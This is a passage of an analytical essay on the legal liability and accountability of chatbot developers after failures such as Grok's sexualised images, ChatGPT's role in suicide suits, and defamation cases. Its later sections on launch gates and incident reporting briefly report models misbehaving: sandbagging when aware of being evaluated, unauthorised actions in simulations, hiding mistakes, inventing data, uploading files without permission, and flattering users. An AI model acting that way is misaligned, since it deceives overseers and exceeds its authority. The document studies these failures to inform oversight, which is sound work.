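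The Commission is also under pressure from Washington. It fined X €120 million in late 2025 for other breaches, including misleading blue checkmarks, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to have that case annulled (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. The complaint is fair about X, but the ban also covers small nudification apps, which the risk-assessment duties would not reach because they apply only to very large services.

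Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue. In February it said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images because of how the Act treats chatbots. In Ofcom's reading, the Act therefore covered an image that Grok posted on X but not the same image delivered privately by the app. Britain's data protection regulator opened separate inquiries into X and xAI, which can cover the app because they concern the use of personal data.

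France is treating the matter as criminal. Ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January, and the Paris prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February and summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April, though neither step is a finding of guilt. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors said his absence would not stop the investigation.

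Canada's privacy commissioner went further than any of these authorities. In June 2026 he concluded that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law.

### American suits over the images

American officials first responded with letters. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* accused the company of creating or helping to create illegal images and demanded immediate action. A week later, 35 attorneys general asked xAI how it would stop Grok from making nonconsensual images, remove those it had made, act against the users responsible, and let people decide whether Grok could edit their posts. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* lists these four demands, three of which concern how xAI handles its product rather than its users.

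Private plaintiffs sued quickly. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a South Carolina woman who posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a revealing bikini. She filed a proposed class action in California on 23 January. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI over images made from photographs of them as minors. Their lawyers at Lieff Cabraser (2026) rely partly on Masha's Law, which lets victims of child sexual abuse images claim damages, and on a federal anti-trafficking law.

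So far, much of the argument in these cases has been about where to hear them, which doesn't settle whether xAI is liable. xAI wants to move the California class action to Texas and asked the judge to halt it in the meantime, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that a New York judge refused to delay a similar case's transfer to Texas.

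State and city governments have mostly used consumer protection law. Baltimore sued in March, Virginia and Oregon on 23 November, and New Mexico on 1 December. One reason may be that the obvious federal statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, fits these cases poorly. The Act makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But it covers nudity and explicit sexual conduct, and many of Grok's pictures showed people in swimwear.

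New Mexico's 83-page complaint alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in the state (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). It names Musk personally as well as his companies. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (Vikram, 2026) quotes the state's claim that there were "dozens" of images of adult and underage residents. The state says employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the company, but its press release does not give the dates of those warnings (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok*). The dates could be important, because a warning before the December launch would suggest that the company knew the danger and went ahead, while a warning on 5 January would show only that it was slow to react.

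The possible penalties depend on how a court counts violations. New Mexico wants $5,000 for each wilful violation and Virginia wants $2,500. If a court treated 60 images as 60 violations, New Mexico's penalty would be $300,000, a small sum for a company owned by SpaceX. If it instead counted each resident misled by a false promise of safety, the total could reach many millions of dollars. Both states also want the companies to give up any profits from the violations.

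### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

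OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The best known comes from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm. Guidelines from 2022 required the model to refuse conversations about self-harm. The May 2024 Model Spec required it to stay in the conversation and give the user room to talk, and the February 2025 version moved suicide from the list of prohibited content to a section on taking care in risky situations.

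OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its protections. It also said he had broken the terms of use, which bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. OpenAI blamed his "misuse" of the product, much as xAI blames its users. That argument is weaker when the user is a distressed teenager, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be minors who ignore the terms.

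OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, so the changes to the rules are partly public, but their purpose and effect are disputed. An instruction to keep listening could have been meant to protect people, since a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to. It could also have led to longer conversations in which the model's safeguards weakened. To show that the change mattered, the parents would have to establish that the older rules would have stopped the conversations, or at least made the death less likely. They can't rely on the flattering GPT-4o update, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after Raine died.

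### Whose content is it?

In the United States, website operators are usually not liable for what their users post. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, no provider of an online service shall be treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If a user fakes a picture at home and posts it on X, the person shown can generally sue the user but not X.

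Grok's case is different because xAI's model produced the new image, using a photograph and a request from the user. The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so the user and xAI could both be providers of the same image. In *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, Miller (2026) expects the Tennessee teenagers' suit to test how far the immunity reaches.

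xAI's best argument is that Grok is a neutral tool, like a photo editor, and that the user decides what it makes. A federal appeals court drew a useful distinction in a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site for finding people to share a home. The site lost its immunity for questions that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation, because it had contributed to the alleged discrimination. It kept its immunity for an open comment box in which people could write what they liked.

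An image generator contributes far more than an open comment box does, because the model produces the most harmful part of the result. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 hearing that AI-generated text goes beyond selecting other people's content and so "is not protected", although his remark was not a ruling. The two lawmakers who wrote Section 230 have also said that it does not cover generative AI. X has warned that people who prompt Grok will be treated as if they had uploaded the content. This fits the company's side of the argument because it treats the image as the user's, but X can punish users without their being the only creators of the images.

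Plaintiffs can also avoid the issue by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed. The appeals court held that Section 230 did not apply, because the claim was about Snap's own design rather than anything users had posted.

Chatbots that find and repeat web pages are a harder case. If ChatGPT quotes a partisan site, another party clearly provided the words. If it merges five sites into a new, false sentence, OpenAI's model has written something that none of those sites published.

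### A chatbot as a defective product

Makers of physical goods can be liable for a defective design even if they made every item as intended. In many states, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. *Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI* reports that the South Carolina woman argues in her suit that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous" because it both makes sexualised fakes and publishes them.

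Virginia's suit is a consumer case, but it contains the sort of evidence a design claim needs. The state alleges that most major AI developers built their products so that people couldn't use them to make sexualised images, and that the Musk companies declined to do so. It writes that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". If the allegation is true, xAI can hardly argue that no safer design was available. Suppose a filter would stop 95 in 100 abusive edits and wrongly block 2 in 100 harmless ones, such as a swimwear shop's picture of its own model. A jury could easily find that the filter was worth using.

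It is less clear whether a chatbot is a "product" at all. The leading ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

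On that distinction, the image cases against xAI look stronger than some of those against OpenAI, because a missing filter is a design choice. When a conversation slowly deepens a delusion, a company will say that the plaintiff is really objecting to the words. Raine's parents can answer that they object to the rules and training that produced those words. A safer design is also harder to specify for such a conversation than for an image editor, because ending the conversation could do harm too.

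### Promises of safety and of neutrality

Under consumer protection law, a state has to show, roughly, that the company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. It doesn't have to prove that the chatbot is defective. Section 230 should not be an obstacle, because the claim is the company's own statement. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

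Virginia's strongest example is its allegation that X made "false, deceptive or misleading" statements in January about changes meant to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, while users could still make such images through the separate app and website. The outcome will depend on exactly what X said. If X promised only that Grok's account on X would stop making these images, the promise is not false just because the app could still make them, although it might still mislead someone who took it to cover Grok as a whole.

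General claims about safety are harder to challenge than specific ones, because courts often excuse vague praise as "puffery", a boast that nobody relies on. Calling protections "industry-leading" is close to puffery, but anyone can test a claim that a company blocks a particular kind of image. Baltimore accuses xAI of promoting Grok as a safe assistant for everyday people, according to GigaLaw's *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*. Since xAI advertised "spicy" content, it can argue that it never posed as cautious. But that marketing also suggests that the permissiveness was deliberate, which weakens xAI's position on claims about Grok's design.

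The same law could apply to a promise of neutrality. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the companies might be deceiving customers who expected neutral answers. His case was weak because Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking, and because ranking presidents is a contested judgement with no correct answer.

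A state would have a stronger case against a company that made a narrower promise. If a company advertised that its chatbot helped both parties equally, and in tests the chatbot repeatedly wrote 800 words for one side and 400 for the other, the state could show that the claim was false. A general claim to be "politically neutral" would be harder to disprove, because the company could probably find one test that its chatbot passes.

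### Output as protected speech

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing most speech, and AI companies argue that it covers what their chatbots produce. Even if a model has no right to speak, its developer may be expressing itself through the model's rules, and users have a right to receive information. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count.

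Her reasoning leaves a gap that matters for political answers. If output were not speech, a government could punish a company whose chatbot criticised it, and readers would lose information that a newspaper could lawfully print. It seems better to treat most output as protected speech and apply existing exceptions, such as those for defamation and sexual images of real children.

Those exceptions cover some of Grok's images more clearly than others. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that the First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children. In 2002 it struck down a ban on computer-made images that involve no real child, but it did not rule on pictures altered to show an identifiable child. Lower courts have since treated those as unprotected. So it matters legally whether an image that "appears" to show a child began as a photograph of a real one. The law is less settled for images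 of adults, particularly those that are humiliating but not explicit.

The first direct test is in Minnesota, which passed a law against nudification technology with fines of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates free speech (Griffith, 2026, *Elon Musk’s AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban*). Judge Donovan Frank declined to suspend the law, so Minnesota can enforce it for now (MPR News, 2026, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*). He cited the harm such images do and xAI's delay in suing, but called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. xAI gave notice of an appeal.

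### A false accusation by ChatGPT

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the leading American case about a chatbot, the Georgia radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group, and ChatGPT told him that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money. The suit did not mention Walters.

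Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, on several grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the document, and OpenAI warned users about errors. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the story was untrue, and he never published it. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and he could not. He had not shown any damage to his reputation either.

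The decision is too narrow to establish that disclaimers protect chatbots from liability. It comes from a state trial court, so it does not bind other judges, and its facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. If Riehl had believed the accusation and an employer had fired Walters over it, Walters would have been able to show damage. A warning at the bottom of a private chat also does little to caution people who read a false accusation in a public reply from Grok.

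The knowledge requirement is awkward to apply to a language model, because nobody at OpenAI had read the sentence before Riehl did. But a company can know about a false statement once someone reports it. Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction. A person who reported the same accusation and found ChatGPT repeating it a month later would have a much stronger claim.

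## What developers owe after a failure

Courts have yet to decide most of the cases against xAI and OpenAI, and winning in court wouldn't show that a company had behaved well. When ChatGPT generated an accusation of embezzlement against Mark Walters, no person had written it and nobody at OpenAI had read it. It is hard to say who, if anyone, is to blame for a sentence like that.

### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this difficulty in 1996. She held that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it through a faulty action, and she warned that software can hide both the cause and the fault. So many people contribute to a program that it is hard to tell whose decision led to the harm, which she called the problem of "many hands". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning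 makes this problem worse. Different teams may collect the data, train the model and monitor it, and all of them may be building on another company's model.

Suppose a chatbot insults a religious group after an update. One employee wrote a careless instruction two years ago, and another disabled it without deleting it. A third released the update that restored it, and a manager approved the release without reading the full prompt. Any of them might have prevented the insult by acting differently, but it would be unfair to put the whole blame on one of them.

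But the company decided how to divide the work. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that developers can meet. A company that can't say who approved an update is also at fault for keeping poor records. The blogger Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that a big corporation is easier to pressure than the scattered, anonymous people who feed one another's delusions online, and that its product is easier to reprogram. That seems right about Grok's public replies but is less true of private chats, where outsiders may learn of the harm only when a family finds the transcript.

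Nissenbaum also warned against excusing errors as "bugs" that nobody can avoid. The excuse is more plausible with language models, because some of their errors are statistical. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer program that was 94 percent accurate in tests. Its makers can fairly say that they expected 6 errors in 100, but if accuracy drops sharply in use, calling the extra errors a "bug" may hide careless work. Similarly, suppose a company expects from its tests that one reply in a million will be hateful, and its chatbot publishes two million replies a day. The company knowingly accepted a rate of two hateful replies a day and should be ready to defend it, but five hundred a day would mean that something has broken.

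### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator controls it and is responsible for the results. If it has a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible. But a machine that learns while in use may do something that neither could have predicted.

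In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer can't justly be held responsible for what the elevator did. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

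The best reply begins with one of his own footnotes, where he concedes that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the elevator without a proper warning of its dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point". For chatbots it is the main point, because a developer can be responsible for releasing a product with a foreseeable kind of fault, even if each instance is a surprise. After Microsoft's Tay, anyone could have predicted that users would bait a chatbot on a social network, though not the exact words of Grok's posts about Hitler.

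Chatbots also differ from the elevator in that a model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers questions, so the developer can test the exact version it plans to release. If a test goes badly, the developer can usually keep the old version running, whereas Matthias suggests that there may be no safe alternative to his elevator.

Before 2025, hardly anyone would have guessed that training a model on insecure code could lead it to recommend violence. The first company whose model did this might have been blameless, though it would still have had to repair the model. Now that researchers have described the effect in published work, a developer's ignorance of it is a much weaker excuse.

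### Accountability without blame

A company can owe people an explanation even if nobody did anything wrong. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. But they have to be possible, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

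Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions, but his definition also shows what was missing after several chatbot failures. OpenAI chose what to disclose about GPT-4o's flattery, and nobody could demand the rest. Musk faced no penalty if he ignored the letter from members of Congress about Grok. Canada came closer to accountability over Grok's images because its privacy commissioner could investigate them and rule that they had violated the law.

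### Four common explanations

Companies tend to explain failures in one of four ways. Each may be true, and each may still leave the company responsible.

A developer's case for blaming the user is strongest when the user worked hard to get around reasonable protections and nobody else saw the result. Someone who spends three hours tricking a chatbot into insulting him privately has little to complain about. The case is much weaker when a simple request is enough, as it usually was for the Reuters reporters who tested Grok's image editor. It is weaker still when the output harms a third person who did nothing to provoke it.

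An employee who acts alone may be more to blame than anyone else at the company. This excuses colleagues and managers if the employee defeated a serious control, for instance by forging a second person's approval. But if one person could change the prompt for millions of users without forging anything, blaming that person only shows that the company had no effective control. xAI gave this kind of explanation in February 2025 and again in May, when it was less excusable because the first incident had exposed the weakness.

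Attributing a failure to old code is a good response to the charge that someone intended the harm, but it doesn't explain why nobody noticed the problem. A program can compare the full prompt the model will receive with the version reviewers approved, and stop the update if they differ. This check is simple, so a company that lets retired instructions return probably didn't run it.

The claim that the model was sound matters most when one company builds the model and another writes its system prompt. If a payroll firm writes a reckless system prompt for a model it rents from OpenAI, the firm deserves most of the blame. When xAI says that Grok's model was sound and the prompt was at fault, it only moves the blame from one of its own teams to another. Whether the claim is true still affects the repair, because a new prompt won't fix a fault in the model.

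### Apologies written by a chatbot

Grok and xAI post from the same account, and some news reports have quoted Grok's apparent admissions as the company's own. Cooper and colleagues repeat Nissenbaum's comparison between blaming a computer and blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet played a part, but it had no intentions and can't be guilty.

An apology from a chatbot also fails for practical reasons. The model usually has no access to the company's records, so it can't determine what went wrong, and it can't commit the company to changing anything. It will often write both a heartfelt apology and a defiant refusal to apologise if a user asks for them. A company should apologise in its own name and through a channel where its chatbot doesn't post, as Google did when Raghavan signed its explanation of Gemini's pictures.

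### Five duties

After a failure, a developer has five duties.

- **Stop the harm.** It should restore the earlier version or switch the feature off before it knows the cause, and the worse the harm, the faster it should act.
- **Remove the output.** It should take down harmful posts and pictures and tell the people they concern, but keep copies for investigators.
- **Repair the cause.** It should fix what went wrong and add a test that would have caught it.
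- **Explain it.** It should publish what changed, when, who had to approve it and what the tests had shown.
- **Answer to outsiders.** It should take questions from a body that can judge its conduct and impose consequences.

The table compares the four main cases.

| Duty | Gemini's pictures, 2024 | GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Grok's posts, July 2025 | Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
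| Stop the harm | Paused within three weeks of launch | Prompt edit after about three days, rollback after about five | Update live for 16 hours | Partial limits from 9 January |
| Remove the output | No recall reported | Private chats; no individual warnings reported | Deleted posts | Fakes still online in June |
| Repair the cause | New image model after six months | Old version restored; new launch rules | Old instructions removed; model's role disputed | Reporters still got such images after the fix |
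| Explain it | Two causes, few details | Detailed, including the ignored warning | Named three lines, not why review missed them | Mostly blamed users |
| Answer to outsiders | Mainly press and users | Mainly press and users at the time | Questions from Congress, without a penalty | Regulators and courts; most cases undecided |

OpenAI gave the best explanation. The worst response was xAI's to the images, even though they did the most evident harm. Outsiders with legal powers have also pressed hardest for answers in that case. Their pressure may be partly why xAI has explained so little, since a company that expects lawsuits knows that its admissions can be used as evidence against it. A regulator could reduce this problem by accepting a confidential report first and publishing the main findings later.

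### Tests that can stop a launch

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and one of how it reported its actions.

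Shelving Astra 6.1 had downsides for OpenAI. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) notes that the decision came just before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes keep its 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch.

However, a model that flattered users or favoured one party could have passed both tests. A release gate also depends on the threshold the company sets. Jackson cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The company can also change the threshold. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation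 as a critical risk in its safety framework. Fortune (2025) also quotes OpenAI as saying it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Models may also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. When Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, examined Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, the model misbehaved much less than its predecessors. But its output also included more frequent remarks that it might be in a test, and its written reasoning once included a greeting to the "evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This made Apollo less confident in the improvement.

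Jackson thinks that OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be making it, given the money at stake. This argument is persuasive for dangers such as hacking. Letting officials decide is riskier for political answers, because an official who can block a model for deception might also block one for its opinions, and Washington's neutrality rule shows how vague such a standard can be. Governments could instead require companies to publish their tests for slant and the results, but let them decide whether to release a model.

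### Staged release and public prompts

A company can release an update to a small share of users first. Suppose an update causes one hateful reply in 10,000, and the chatbot writes a million replies a day. A full release would produce about 100 hateful replies on the first day. A release to 3 percent of users would produce about three, and the chance of seeing at least one among those 30,000 replies is

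1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 95 percent.

The company would therefore very probably have a chance to catch the fault if someone was looking for it. Rarer faults need a larger or longer trial. A staged release is also little use against faults that users enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery.

Publishing the system prompt lets outsiders look for bad instructions. A public prompt is useful only if it is complete, as the gap in Grok's published history showed. It should also show when each line took effect. An outside auditor could check the published text by comparing it with what the model receives. Neither publication nor an audit reveals a slant that comes from training.

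### Incident reporting

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a voluntary process for disclosing misbehaviour by its models (*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, appeal to senior leadership. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI will report simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones will take longer. The first six reports described models that hid mistakes, invented data or uploaded files without permission. The earliest incident happened in October 2025, almost a year before OpenAI disclosed it.

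California, New York and the EU require some reports. The three laws cover only developers of the most advanced models and differ in the harms they include. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices match the Californian and European rules.

| Law | What developers must report | Usual deadline | Would it cover the four cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals or alters it; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Almost certainly none |
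| New York, due to take effect in January 2027 | Largely the same incidents as California | 72 hours | Almost certainly none |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 10 days for a death and 15 for most other harms, under a voluntary code | Possibly the sexualised images |

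California counts a harm as catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports a similar threshold in OpenAI's own document. Grok's praise of Hitler fell far below that threshold. The European definition is broader, and the sexualised images might qualify because making them misused people's personal data. A death linked to a chatbot could also qualify, if the developer accepted the link or a regulator established it.

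None of these laws clearly requires a company to report that an update made its chatbot antisemitic for a day, or that it began helping one party more than the other. Applying the strict rules to every offensive answer would overwhelm regulators with reports. A more proportionate approach would be a public log where companies list each update they withdrew because of the chatbot's answers, with the dates, the cause and roughly how many people it reached. OpenAI's voluntary process could easily include such cases, since flattery was also behaviour the company hadn't wanted.

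### Outside audits

Tests of a company's chatbots would be more believable if outsiders ran them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI, an organisation that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026 to promote outside audits. AVERI's framework defines four levels of assurance. MINT Research also describes tests in which the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train its model to answer them. Tests of political slant could use the same method, with new questions each year.

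OpenAI has begun letting auditors work inside the company. In November 2026 it announced that staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Those rules matter because an auditor who depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's testing of an earlier model, OpenAI read the report before publication and asked for one change. METR (2025) removed a reference to a confidential draft and says its conclusions stayed the same. METR's disclosure of the change is reassuring, but readers must still trust METR that the missing passage was unimportant.

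Auditors can question a company and judge it, but they usually can't punish it. Bovens points out that the same is true of many public audit offices, which expose waste and leave parliament to act. An audit of a chatbot would have more effect if a regulator or a large customer acted on the result.

### Public input into the rules

Some companies have asked the public what their chatbots should do. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans suggest rules and vote on them, then trained a model on the resulting rules. That model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules and was about as helpful, so public input needn't make a chatbot worse.

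But helping to write rules doesn't hold anyone to account. Bovens separates consultation from accountability because consultation comes before a decision and accountability comes after it. A panel that approved a rule on political questions in January can't tell whether the company followed it in July unless the panel has the test results and the power to ask about them. A vote can also produce a slanted rule if one side has more voters, which is a reason to look for rules that both sides approve.

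### Do heavier controls make chatbots refuse too much?

Stricter controls may make chatbots less useful. A company that faces lawsuits for harmful answers but no penalty for unhelpful ones will tend to refuse anything doubtful. The imaginary filter described earlier stops 95 in 100 abusive requests and wrongly blocks 2 in 100 harmless ones. If half of a million requests are abusive, it blocks 475,000 abusive requests and 10,000 harmless ones. But if only one in 1,000 of those million requests is abusive, it blocks 950 abusive requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. The same filter could therefore suit an image editor that many people abuse but not a chatbot that mostly answers questions about wages.

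This is a good argument against putting strict filters everywhere, but it has little force against staged releases, complete records, incident reports and audits, because these don't block requests. Launch tests that count only harmful answers as failures can encourage refusals, so they should count unnecessary refusals too. Under such tests, Google would have had to check that Gemini could draw the white veterinarian as well as the Vikings.
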